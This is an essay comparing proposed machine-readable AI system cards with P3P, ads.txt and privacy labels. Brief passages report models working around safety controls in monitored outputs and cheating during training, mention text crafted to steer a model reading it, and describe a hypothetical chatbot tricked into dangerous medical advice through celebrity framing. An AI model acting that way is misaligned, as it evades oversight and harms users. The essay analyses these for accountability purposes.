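# Machine-readable disclosure for AI systems: lessons from P3P, ads.txt and app privacy labels

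## What a machine-readable disclosure is, and what AI developers publish now

A machine-readable disclosure is a statement that someone publishes about their own product or conduct in a fixed format, so that software can parse it without interpreting prose. A website can use one to state what it does with visitors' data, and an app developer can do the same for an app. Companies that build AI models publish test results, known weaknesses and judgments of how dangerous a model might be, mostly as prose in documents called model cards and system cards. Several groups now propose putting the same facts into a fixed format. Whether that would help depends on whether the statements would be true and whether anyone would act on them. Three older standards provide evidence on both points: P3P for website privacy policies, ads.txt for the sale of advertising, and the privacy labels in app stores.

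A single statement is enough to show the parts. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5.2. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026 to grade AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. As a sentence:

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

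A person takes this in at once. A program has to work out that 5.2 belongs to the name of the model, that 2.0 belongs to the name of the test, and that only 49.1 is a result. The same statement as a record leaves nothing to work out:

```
model:          claude-fable-5-2
test:           FrontierCode 2.0
score_percent:  49.1
effort:         xhigh
```

Anthropic is the discloser here, the party that makes the statement. The schema lists the fields a disclosure may contain and the values each may take. In this example, it might require score_percent to be a number between 0 and 100 and effort to be one of five agreed words. A relying party is any person, firm or program that makes a decision based on the disclosure, such as a software company that buys whichever model scores highest.

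The effort field records how much computation the model could use on each task. In the same row of its table, Anthropic gives 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with the note "Medium effort". According to a footnote, scores come from each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise, and Anthropic's recent models ran with their safeguards on. A program that read only the first three fields would rank Google's model below Anthropic's and miss the difference in settings. A complete record would need more than these four fields.

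### Four tests of a disclosure standard

Calling a disclosure standard a success can mean four things. Adoption is the proportion of those able to publish the disclosure who do. Validity is whether a disclosure follows the format's rules, regardless of whether its content is true. Accuracy is whether that content is true of the product or conduct it describes. Use is whether relying parties change a decision because of the disclosure.

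Suppose ten developers could publish the four-field record and nine of them do, so adoption is 90%. If five of those nine enter "about half" in the score field, validity is poor despite the high adoption, because a program that expects a number will reject those five files.

If a developer fills in every field in the correct format but writes "max" for the effort level when the test ran at "high", the record passes every check because "max" is a permitted value. The error can't be detected from the file alone. A similar error occurred in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, said the model had done best on a test called Vending-Bench at "max effort". Two days after the date on the card, the company corrected this to "high effort". It also changed the label "Mythos", the name of a sister product, to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Both errors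 appear to be innocent, but checking the record against a schema would not have caught them, nor would it catch a deliberate falsehood of the same kind.

Records can also be accurate but unused. Suppose all nine developers publish true records, but a hospital buys whichever model its existing software supplier bundles. Or the hospital's software could download the nine files every night and store them in a database that no one consults. Download counts would then look good even though the records changed no decision.

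A standard can also pass a later test and fail an earlier one. One careful developer may publish a valid and accurate record in a format that everyone else ignores. Buyers may act on false records, and the more they use them, the more harm the errors do. The four tests are worth keeping separate mainly because some take much more work to measure than others. A program can count files and check their syntax in an afternoon, but checking accuracy means finding out what happened, usually from someone other than whoever published the record. Checking accuracy also doesn't catch omissions. A developer that publishes the one evaluation on which its model did well, and leaves out five others, has still published an accurate record.

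### Model cards and system cards

The model card came first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed publishing a short document with each trained model that describes its intended uses, its test results under various conditions and its limits. Their examples covered two small, single-purpose models, one that detected smiling faces and one that detected toxic comments. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) traces the idea to warning labels on food and electronics, and describes model cards as now standard practice at every major laboratory.

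A system card describes an AI system as people encounter it, including its safeguards, tests and known risks. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* cites an early example about how Instagram ranks its feed, which was published with an explicit acknowledgement that a model card does not cover the whole system around a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A document about the model alone could be identical for both, even though what a user can get out of them differs a lot. In practice, laboratories use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely.

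The documents have also grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 210 pages long and reports tests in seven areas.

| Area | Pages, roughly | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk) | 31 | The model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon; it could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
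| Cyber | 14 | No evidence of a critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety (the model acting through tools) | 13 | Inconclusive result on a simulated covert influence campaign |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 49 | Workarounds of safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |
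| Model welfare | 27 | The model's most frequent concern is whether its reports about itself are valid |
| Capabilities | 40 | Performance equal to or better than Fable 5's at about half the cost per task on agentic coding tests |

Some of these would fit easily into a record. A rate below 0.01% is a number, although a schema would have to define what counts as a workaround and specify which outputs the company monitored. "Inconclusive" could be one of three permitted values. The weapons finding is a yes or no on each of two thresholds, but a field would hold only those answers and omit the pages of argument behind them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who publishes very long analyses of these cards, says the November card for the next version gives plenty of figures on biological risk. Graders estimated, for example, that reproducing the test teams' work without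 the model would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for an earlier model. He objects that Anthropic has not made clear how high a number would have crossed the threshold. He thinks the company's judgments are mostly right but ultimately rest on "vibes". If he is right, a structured card would include the figures and the verdicts but no rule connecting them, because none exists yet.

Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations itself, though outside groups such as the AI evaluator METR contributed some. It generally took the figures for competitors' models from the competitors' publications or from public leaderboards. The card is therefore a disclosure in the full sense, a party's statement about its own product.

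Cards from different companies are hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards with supporting release pages and evaluation reports, about 476,000 words in total. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some cards were mostly capability scores and others mostly safety tests. Where two companies reported the same test, they might have used different effort settings, subsets of the tasks or supporting software. Campsie, Hall and wisdom tried to fit the most useful parts of a release onto something the size of a Pokémon card, in effect inventing a schema and filling it in for the companies. Academic researchers have started similar work. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) turns one of OpenAI's cards into formal models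 of safety requirements.

As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to publish its system card as structured data, though a little-noticed file could exist. Anthropic issues its cards as PDFs with a fairly consistent outline. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, opens with the same areas in the same order as the card published three weeks earlier. Section numbers can still change, so they are a poor substitute for named fields. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts findings from pilot use in section 6.2. In the November card, judging by the section numbers Mowshowitz follows, those findings are in 6.3, and a program that looked in 6.2 again would collect results on cheating during training.

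Many model cards on Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, begin with a block of metadata where developers can list the licence, training datasets and some test results as named fields. This is the nearest thing to a structured card, but it covers only a small part of what a system card covers. Red Hat, a software company outside the leading laboratories, has published a system card for its customer chatbot and, with it, called for a common machine-readable standard. The company expects deployment tools to generate and read such cards.

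### What software can find and interpret

"Machine-readable" is a loose term, and the easiest way to satisfy it accomplishes almost nothing. In *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, Vaughan (2026) gives the example of a website's terms of service pasted whole into a file in JSON, a common text format for data. Programs can open the file, but it contains only a long string of legal prose. A developer could do the same with a 210-page system card, and the result would be a JSON file.

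Thom Vaughan of the Common Crawl Foundation published the text in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, the format for proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It is an individual draft that no working group backs, and it expires in January 2027 unless renewed. It mainly covers how websites specify what crawlers may do with their content, but Vaughan notes that the framework doesn't depend on that subject. The framework also fits the FrontierCode record well.

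Vaughan breaks machine readability into five properties, two of which anyone can judge from the file alone. A file is parseable if every program that follows the rules recovers the same structure from it, and the four-field record passes. It is interpretable if each term points to a published definition that software can identify, so that two programs give the term the same meaning. In Vaughan's example, readers have to guess what a field named "may_train" means. The term "train-ai", in a vocabulary now under development at the Task Force, has a meaning fixed by a specification. The record does less well on this property, since nothing in it defines how one company's "Xhigh" compares with another's. Even the name of a test may not settle what a score means. Anthropic notes that each laboratory's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test in the same table as the 49.1%, come from a different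 set of tasks. Two records could therefore have identical field names but report results from different tasks.

The other three properties depend on things outside the file. A disclosure is discoverable if a program can use a general method to find it from the name of the thing it describes. The standard example is robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages crawlers may fetch. It is at the same path on every site, so a crawler can find it. There is no comparable rule for finding the address of claude-fable-5-2's system card from the model's name. A disclosure is actionable if it gives a program enough information to make the decision it has to make. The FrontierCode record is enough for a buyer whose rule is "above 45%", but it has no information for a school that wants to know how the model talks to children about self-harm. A disclosure is verifiable if a program can confirm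 that it came from a party entitled to make it and that nobody has altered it since.

Vaughan does not count a language model's reading of prose as meeting any of these conditions. He argues that crawlers visit far too many pages to read the terms of each one, that a model's answer may be confidently wrong, and that a hostile author can write text that steers the model. The first objection is weak for system cards, because there are only a few dozen of them and a current model can read all 476,000 words of the Campsie collection quickly and cheaply. The other two apply more strongly, because whoever writes a system card has an interest in how it reads, and two models may extract different answers from the same paragraph.

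Some of Vaughan's terms are close to the four tests but differ from them. A program can check the validity of a parseable record with a published schema. An actionable record could settle a decision, but it isn't used until somebody lets it do so. Verifiability and accuracy are the easiest to confuse. Vaughan's example is C2PA, a system that attaches signed records of origin to images and other media. A C2PA signature proves who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. If Anthropic signed the FrontierCode record, a buyer could be certain that the figure of 49.1% came from Anthropic, but would know no more than before about how the model did on the test.

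## Four views on whether structured AI disclosure will work

A buyer who knows only that the 49.1% figure came from Anthropic still has to decide whether to rely on it. Most researchers and engineers who have written about structured disclosure want a common format, but they disagree about what else is needed to make it useful. Some expect useful tools to follow once the format exists. Others think it will fail without enforcement, or that nobody can design it in advance, or that even truthful disclosures will change little.

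### Format first, tools afterwards

Five employees of Red Hat, the company that published a card for its customer chatbot, make the most detailed case for starting with the format. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue that companies rely too heavily on people to write system cards. They propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, a file that a company's build process produces along with the product.

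Companies that ship software already run automated jobs that assemble, test and release it. Under the proposal, those jobs also fill in the card. They copy the model version and test results from the company's register of models, the safety filters' version from their settings, and the known hazards from the tracker where engineers log faults. A program then checks the file against a schema, signs it, gives it the release's version number and generates a web page for readers. This would probably have prevented the mislabelled effort setting in the Claude Fable 5 card, because the label would have come from the test's configuration rather than from an editor.

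Many programs can read a system's card once it exists as a file. A release gate, a check that runs before new software goes live, could block a system whose card has no security contact, lists a hazard but not what the company has done about it, or shows older safety filters than the previous card. A purchasing department could use the same card to answer its standard questionnaire. An AI agent looking for a service could download the card from a public address and reject any system below a preset standard.

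Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that it gives dangerous medical advice when they frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company logs the fault as ASH-2025-0142 (ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard, and the numbering follows the format of CVE identifiers for software security flaws). It tightens a filter, adds a line to the chatbot's instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard and the fix. A customer's software can compare this with version 1.2 and detect the change without anyone reading a report.

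They also reply to companies that would rather not publish so much. They tell those afraid of helping competitors that a model's basic architecture is no longer what makes it valuable, and that firms treat too much ordinary training data as secret. For those afraid of helping attackers, they cite open-source software, where openness led to faster fixes. They would publish the design and the general hazards but give exact attack prompts only to trusted parties. They expect automation to handle the upkeep.

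The paper describes only a proof of concept so far, a script that merges build data with a template and produces a web page. Each vendor would decide how much to reveal. Until a central body exists, each would also number its own hazards, which the paper acknowledges could cause overlaps and misinformation. A more serious problem is that a gate that blocks unresolved hazards gives engineers near a deadline a reason not to log them. Managers inside a company can look at the tracker and ask questions, but a customer who runs the gate sees only the card.

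The idea predates Red Hat's version. The EU's AI Act was about to require detailed, up-to-date documentation for high-risk systems, but the European Commission's draft request for technical standards did not ask for one on documentation. To fill this gap, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues proposed in *AI Cards* (2024) a visual summary in nine sections, from intended use to risk profile, linked to a file that holds the details in defined terms. A regulator could query the file to check, for example, whether a provider had taken any measure against discrimination.

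The sample card describes an illustrative tool that watches students during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour, with more false alarms for students who wear glasses. To test whether such cards would be useful, the researchers introduced them to 23 master's students in data protection and law and then surveyed them. The students generally thought the cards would help with compliance checks, and rated the framework 66.3 out of 100 on a usability scale. This is some evidence that the idea makes sense to people with relevant training, but hardly any that a company would fill in the file or that a regulator would query it. The researchers left adoption to be assessed later.

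Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file about something different. A Policy Card lists what an AI agent may do in a particular deployment. A rule for a shop's refund agent might look like this:

```
subject:    refund-agent
action:     issue_refund
resource:   customer_account
condition:  amount > 500
effect:     require_escalation
```

A rule's effect is always allow, deny or require_escalation, so software between the agent and the shop's accounts can apply the rule every time the agent acts. Mavračić's validator also rejects some cards that follow the format but make no sense, such as one that has the shop review its logs every 90 days but delete them after 30.

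This avoids part of the accuracy problem. If the payment software reads the card and holds back large refunds, the card's claim that the agent can't issue them alone is true because the software enforces it. Few facts in a system card could work that way, since no payment gate or filter can make it true that a model scored 49.1% or that testers found no critical flaw.

### A format with enforcement and real choice

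Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped develop P3P and then studied how websites used it. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012), she concluded that standardized privacy notices had failed users and would keep failing them without enforcement and a usable way to act on the notices.

She argues that few companies bother to publish a disclosure that no software reads, because they gain nothing from it. If browsers, search engines and app platforms begin to reward companies that publish, more will do so, but a company can then collect the reward with a flattering statement, whether or not it is true. Somebody therefore has to punish false statements. She had seen this problem with P3P. When Internet Explorer began to block certain cookies from sites without an acceptable statement, many sites posted faulty or meaningless ones.

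Enforcement alone would not give users a real choice, because an accurate notice is of little help to people who wrongly believe their privacy tools are working. In 2011 Cranor's group asked 48 internet users to set up tools meant to limit targeted advertising. The group found significant usability problems with all nine tools it tested, and many participants believed they had blocked the advertising companies when they had not.

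Cranor still wants common, fairly rigid formats. An earlier "layered" privacy notice had standard headings but let companies decide what to put under them, and people who tested it didn't know where to look for a particular fact. She also thinks software has to do some of the reading, because a single website visit may involve more companies than anyone could check. She is pessimistic because she has watched the same cycle repeat. Regulators take an interest, companies launch a scheme, then regulators move on and companies lose interest too. By her account, online privacy was about the same in 2012 as in 1996.

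In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents. They blame weak enforcement for the failure of both P3P and Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user. They contrast these with Global Privacy Control, a signal that tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data. California law gives the signal legal force and requires every browser to offer it from 2027, and three states' attorneys general have brought cases over it. Compliance is improving "steadily, albeit slowly".

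Kochar and colleagues also audited the privacy settings of 30 AI products in October 2026. The companies' documentation gave the default for only 40% of the settings, so users often can't tell what happens if they do nothing. In one of the team's prototypes, an agent researches a phone across eight publishers' sites and passes on the user's request for privacy. The publishers that honour the request stop logging the visit, but the AI provider's log hardly changes.

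They say that few websites adopted P3P because it lacked enforcement. Cranor attributes the low adoption mainly to a lack of incentives, and thinks that missing enforcement made the P3P statements unreliable. If she is right, fines for false system cards might make the published cards more truthful without leading more companies to publish them.

The same scepticism appears in work on web crawlers. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, describes several files that websites publish for machines as "declarations with nothing behind them". One of them is ads.txt, in which a website lists the firms allowed to sell its advertising space. In Chowdhury's design, the server checks what it can, such as a crawler's identity and payment, before it sends a page. Audits and contracts have to cover the rest, since a crawler can sign a false statement of purpose. However, the description fits ads.txt poorly,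 because advertising buyers have backed the file with their spending.

### Standards that grow out of practice

The AI Disclosures Project, a research group, doubts that anyone can write a complete standard at the outset. Its *I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025) starts from computer networks. When a browser requests a page, it sends the server a description of itself and the formats and languages it accepts, and the server returns a code for whether the request succeeded. Companies that have never dealt with each other can build on these exchanges because the messages all have the same form. The Project sees disclosure in general as a language that lets independent parties work together, and the consumer warning label as a very narrow version of it.

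The historical case for starting small rests largely on the defeat of Open Systems Interconnect, a careful seven-layer plan for a global network that European telephone monopolies and most governments supported. An informal community of researchers built a simpler set of protocols, got them working and added to them, and these became the internet instead. Companies in the United States began to converge on common accounting principles only after the crash of 1929, and the rules of the road took decades to settle. The Project concludes that disclosure standards "are not imposed; they evolve", and that AI disclosures should begin with a minimal set. Under that approach, a standard for system cards might start with something like the four-field FrontierCode record and add hazards only once buyers' software was using the scores.

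Even a small set of operating measures could be valuable if companies reported it regularly. AI companies now treat a model's persuasiveness as a risk to reduce, but a company that depended on advertising might prefer to increase it. Comparable figures over time would show when that change began. The Project says that now is the time for rules on disclosing such measures, but that it is too early to standardise how companies report them. The two positions are compatible if companies have to report something while the format is still being settled.

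The comparison with networks is weaker for claims about safety. If a server sends a malformed message, the connection fails and its owner has a reason to fix it. A driver on the wrong side of the road is in immediate danger. But when a developer understates a hazard, nothing breaks, and the developer may sell more. Some of the Project's own examples also involve compulsion. American towns could use unmarked speed limits to collect fines from drivers until laws in the 1940s required them to put up signs. At the end of the essay, the Project also asks for means of enforcement. The history it recounts is a good reason to start small and revise often, but it doesn't show that companies will publish unwelcome facts voluntarily.

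### True disclosures that change little

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what a disclosure law would achieve even if companies obeyed it. They write only about training data, but much of their argument also applies to other parts of a system card. They identify three fallacies, which they call the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

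The specification gap arises when lawmakers ask for facts that can't serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. A summary saying that some of the data is copyrighted doesn't tell a novelist whether a model learned from her book. She would need to submit the text and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current policy requires it. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even representative data don't guarantee an unbiased model, because developers can weight some examples more heavily during training.

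Part of the gap in AB 2013 came from lobbying. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. After objections, legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary". They also allowed developers to give ranges instead of exact figures. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing a clear goal and finding the least disclosure that would achieve it. Lawmakers can then require that much, or researchers can develop ways to verify a claim while revealing less.

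The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates of "nutrition labels" for AI rarely examine how well food labels have worked. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and does not provide for audits. The consumer law that probably applies caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure can cost a developer much more, since admitting to using copyrighted books gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. OpenAI and Google responded to the law with brief, general statements, Anthropic published a more detailed one, and xAI sued to block the law.

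To close this gap, the authors propose making one agency responsible, giving it enough resources and scaling the penalties to the violation. They also propose that governments not require facts that nobody can verify unless they first build a process for verifying them.

The impact gap remains even if the law requires the right facts and companies report them truthfully. Readers may not understand the disclosures. American home-loan borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not curbed predatory lending. Buyers may also have no better option, for example if every model that writes good news copy was trained on copyrighted text. Companies may also respond in a way nobody wanted. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was unlikely to bring a penalty. An AI developer could likewise list thousands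 of data sources in no useful order, or write only "publicly available online content".

The remedies are to write for journalists, researchers and non-profit groups who can turn technical disclosures into advice, to give all companies one format and one website for submitting them, and to revise the rules as companies find ways around them. But most of the evidence on impact comes from people reading forms, and software can read many forms without tiring. A machine-readable card could do a lot to reduce overload, but it couldn't help a buyer who has no acceptable alternative.

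### The questions that evidence can settle

Sidhpurwala, Cranor and Shen all want a common format, but they disagree about what happens after a company publishes its disclosure. Evidence that a common format would be convenient therefore won't settle much between them, though earlier standards have tested most of the points they disagree on.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect release gates and purchasing tools to read the cards once a schema exists. The best support for this format-first view would be a standard that no law required but that led ordinary software to refuse or change something soon after its release. Files that stayed public and correctly formatted for years without any program acting on them would count heavily against it.

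A related question is whether adoption depends on a gatekeeper, meaning a relying party that can refuse something the discloser wants, such as a sale, a cookie or a place in an app store. Cranor's reasoning implies that adoption will jump when the refusals start, mainly among companies that need what the gatekeeper controls. The AI Disclosures Project's history suggests that a simple and useful format should spread before anyone refuses anything. Comparing adoption before and after the first refusals would help to test these predictions, although a gatekeeper may choose a format because it is already spreading.

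Widely adopted disclosures can still be false, so it matters how they came to be published. A store can make a form compulsory by rejecting any app whose developer leaves it blank. Alternatively, a relying party can check a disclosure against a counterpart record, meaning a record of the same fact kept by someone else. If unchecked compulsory forms proved mostly accurate, Cranor's worry about misrepresentation would look exaggerated. If they were often wrong but files with a counterpart record were mostly right, her worry would be justified, but checking against a second record might replace some of the work she assigns to regulators. If both were often wrong, the case for penalties would be stronger.

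It is harder to establish whether penalties help, because a law can punish companies for disclosing nothing, for disclosing false information, or for both. The views of Cranor, Kochar and Shen would all gain support if the accuracy of disclosures improved more after enforcement began than it did at similar companies the law doesn't cover. Their views would lose support if companies responded by publishing less, using vaguer wording or over-reporting, as the food companies did with sesame. A fine for false statements is especially likely to backfire where publication is voluntary, because a company can avoid the risk by publishing nothing.

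Finally, Shen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone can check claims about AI. A model may have memorised a passage that nobody can get it to reproduce, and it can also produce a passage word for word that was never in its training data, so its output is an unreliable guide to what it was trained on. Nor can questioning a model reveal whether its developer obtained consent from the people whose data it used. Outsiders can check benchmark scores by running the test again, provided they have access to the model, the tasks and the settings. Each field in a system card therefore has to be assessed separately. Gatekeepers and regulators would have a basis for enforcement if outsiders could reproduce most of the important entries or compare them with someone else's records. If most of those entries rested on the developer's own judgment or on records that only the developer held, neither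 a release gate nor a fine could do much about a false one, because nobody would know that it was false.

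## P3P: why websites' machine-readable privacy policies failed

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) relied on Microsoft's Internet Explorer to accept or block certain cookies according to a site's P3P statement. By 2010, a third of the statements that researchers collected broke P3P's rules, but Internet Explorer accepted almost all of the faulty ones.

In the mid-1990s the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection regulator, took an interest in online privacy. Nobody could realistically read a long policy at every website, so companies and consumer groups began looking for a technical answer. According to Cranor, early supporters imagined browsers that would negotiate with websites. A shopper might refuse to deal with one store and accept a discount from another in exchange for data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical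 standards for the web, took up the work in 1997. It dropped negotiation, largely because it was complicated to build and companies weren't interested. P3P 1.0 came out in April 2002. W3C (2002) credited the work to a group that included privacy advocates, technology companies and data protection commissioners.

### The full policy

A site that adopted P3P wrote its privacy policy in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. A second file gave browsers the policy's location and the pages it covered. Most sites kept this file at the same address, /w3c/p3p.xml, so browsers could find it.

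*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with a hypothetical shopper, Claudia, who has set her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number. The browser reads the policies for a store's home page and catalogue and shows no warning. At the checkout, where a separate policy applies, it warns her and explains what the store will do with the number. She can then continue with the order or cancel it.

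Each policy named the company and stated whether visitors could see their own data and how they could settle a dispute. The rest of the policy was one or more statements about particular kinds of data, with values chosen from fixed lists.

| Field | Permitted values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Category of data | 17 | physical (a postal address or phone number); preference (tastes and interests) |
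| Purpose | 12 | current (providing the service the visitor asked for); telemarketing |
| Recipient | 6 | ours (the site and companies that work for it); unrelated (companies whose privacy policies the site doesn't know) |
| Retention | 5 | stated-purpose (only as long as the task takes); indefinitely |

For most purposes and recipients, a website could also say whether the practice always applied, applied only if users opted in, or applied unless they opted out.

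Suppose an online bookshop uses postal addresses only to deliver orders. It also records what each customer likes to read, under a code number instead of a name, and sells these records to other companies. Without the XML markup, its two statements would be:

```
categories:  physical
purpose:     current
recipient:   ours
retention:   stated-purpose

categories:  preference
purpose:     pseudo-analysis
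recipient:   unrelated
retention:   indefinitely
```

A browser could read a shop's P3P policy and tell a customer that the shop sells data about her tastes but doesn't share her address. A P3P policy lists only what a site does, so if it omits a practice, the site is in effect denying it. The specification prohibits false or misleading statements, but it acknowledges that P3P has no technical means of making a site follow its policy. It leaves enforcement to laws and industry programmes.

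### Internet Explorer's rule

Internet Explorer used a P3P "compact policy" to decide what to do with a cookie, and ignored the full policy. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again later. If a newspaper's page contains an advertisement from another company's server, that company can set a third-party cookie and then recognise the same browser on every other site where it advertises. P3P allowed a server to send a compact policy with the cookie so that browsers could decide quickly. The compact policy was a row of three- or four-letter codes that summarised the full policy. Compact policies were optional, but a site that used one also had to publish a full policy.

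By default, Internet Explorer blocked any third-party cookie that had no compact policy. If there was a policy, the browser compared its codes with a list of combinations that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory, broadly those in which a company used identifying information without giving people a choice. It blocked the cookie if any of these combinations appeared and otherwise accepted it. If a cookie from the site the person was visiting had an unsatisfactory policy, the browser kept it until the end of the session and then deleted it.

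A valid compact policy needed at least one code each for access, purpose, recipient, retention and category of data, unless the site declared that it collected nothing identifiable. Internet Explorer didn't check that a policy included these codes, that its codes existed or that they were consistent with each other. The table applies the browser's rule to five cases. Real websites sent the last two policies, and the two before them are made up to fit Microsoft's description of the rule.

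| Sent with a third-party cookie | Valid under P3P? | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| No compact policy | Yes, since it was optional | Block |
| CAO CON OUR IND PHY (keeps postal addresses indefinitely and uses them for marketing) | Yes | Block |
| CAO CONo OUR IND PHY (the same, but people can opt out of the marketing) | Yes | Accept |
| CAO PSA OUR (no category of data and no retention period) | No | Accept |
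| AMZN (no such code) | No | Accept |

A company that sent AMZN as its policy had listed no data and no purposes, so the browser had no reason to reject the policy. A company therefore looked better if it disclosed less, as long as it sent something.

The imaginary bookshop would do badly under this rule even though its full policy is accurate. A compact policy can't keep the two statements apart, so the shop has to put all the codes in one row:

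```
CAO CUR PSA OUR UNR STP IND PHY PRE
```

PHY stands for postal addresses and UNR for unrelated companies. The row doesn't show that only the reading tastes go to those companies, so the shop appears to sell its customers' addresses without letting them object. Internet Explorer would probably block its cookies on other sites. The shop could avoid this by deleting PHY, which would make the policy false, or by sending only the word BOOK.

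Cranor says that real companies also struggled to write accurate compact policies without seeming to use data far more widely than they did. She thinks Internet Explorer would probably have blocked Facebook's third-party cookies if Facebook had translated its real policy faithfully, partly because compact policies ran separate statements together and partly because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking. W3C's draft of P3P 1.1 would have let compact policies keep statements separate, but W3C never finished that version and Internet Explorer never adopted the change.

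### Who published P3P policies

When version 1.0 came out, six of the ten most popular websites and 30% of the top hundred already used P3P, according to figures from Cranor in the April 2002 news report *Finally, Agreement on P3P*. A gatekeeper was already involved by then. Microsoft had been promoting P3P as part of its browser since at least March 2001, and companies that depended on third-party cookies knew the cookie rule was coming. Cranor credits that rule with widespread adoption among advertising networks, and says P3P never became common beyond those companies and the most popular sites.

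The best measurements of how often people would come across a full P3P policy are from the summer of 2005. In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007) took 19,999 typical queries from AOL users and 940 from Google's shopping search. They ran these through search engines and checked the first 20 results for each. About 10% of the results for the AOL queries had a P3P policy, compared with 21% for the shopping queries.

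These percentages overstate how many companies had decided to adopt P3P. Twenty domains supplied more than half of the P3P results for typical searches, and Yahoo's policy alone accounted for 28%. Yahoo also hosted websites for other businesses and automatically attached its own policy to them. A shop could therefore have a P3P policy it hadn't written, and that policy might describe Yahoo's practices better than the shop's.

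A legal requirement had a clearer effect. According to *Many Failures*, by the research group World Privacy Forum, the E-Government Act of 2002 made federal agencies put their privacy policies into a machine-readable format, and P3P was the only one that qualified. Cranor and colleagues checked the same list of government sites twice. In 2003, 7 of the 338 sites they could reach had a P3P policy, about 2%. In 2006, 104 of 321 did, or 32%. Over the same period, adoption fell slightly on a list of shopping sites, from 13.2% to 12.6%, and stayed at about 18.5% on a list of the 500 most visited sites. Government sites made up roughly two thirds of the net increase across all the lists. The mandate evidently worked much better than companies' incentives at the time, but about two thirds of the government sites still had no P3P policy more than three years after the law passed.

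### Conflicts between full policies and prose

To check whether full P3P policies were accurate, Cranor and colleagues had students read the prose privacy policies of 21 popular sites and code them in P3P's terms, which took 20 to 40 minutes per policy. They compared the results with the sites' own P3P files and found 217 conflicts, with at least one for every site.

The bank Wachovia had one of the worst files. Customers could open accounts on its website, but its P3P policy said the bank collected no contact details and no government identification such as Social Security numbers. The P3P policy also said the bank did not contact customers for marketing, while its prose policy said it did. When the researchers wrote to ask about this, customer service replied that Wachovia had never had a P3P policy.

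Other companies declared too much in their P3P files. Yahoo declared that it might collect health and political information, which its prose policy didn't mention. The researchers suspected that Yahoo had written the file broadly enough to cover every service it ran or might add. This was safer for users than Wachovia's version, although such a broad policy does little to help them choose between sites.

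The errors more often made companies' privacy practices look better than worse. At the strictest of three preset levels of privacy protection, a program reading the prose policies would have warned users about six sites whose P3P files triggered no warning. The reverse was true of three sites. At the middle level, the counts were seven and one. The comparison can't show which version was true, since a company can also publish a false prose policy.

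The fixed format did have one benefit. P3P required every site to give a retention period, and 12 of the 21 companies disclosed one in their P3P files that they had left out of their human-readable privacy policies. But 11 of the 21 chose a value that required them to publish a schedule for deleting the data, and none of those 11 had published one.

### Invented and copied compact policies

The compact policies, the ones Internet Explorer acted on, were worse. For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues started with 55,636 web addresses, most of which had sent a compact policy in the past. In August 2010 their software visited each address and retrieved compact policies from 33,139. The study therefore measures the quality of compact policies among sites that used them, but does not measure how many sites did.

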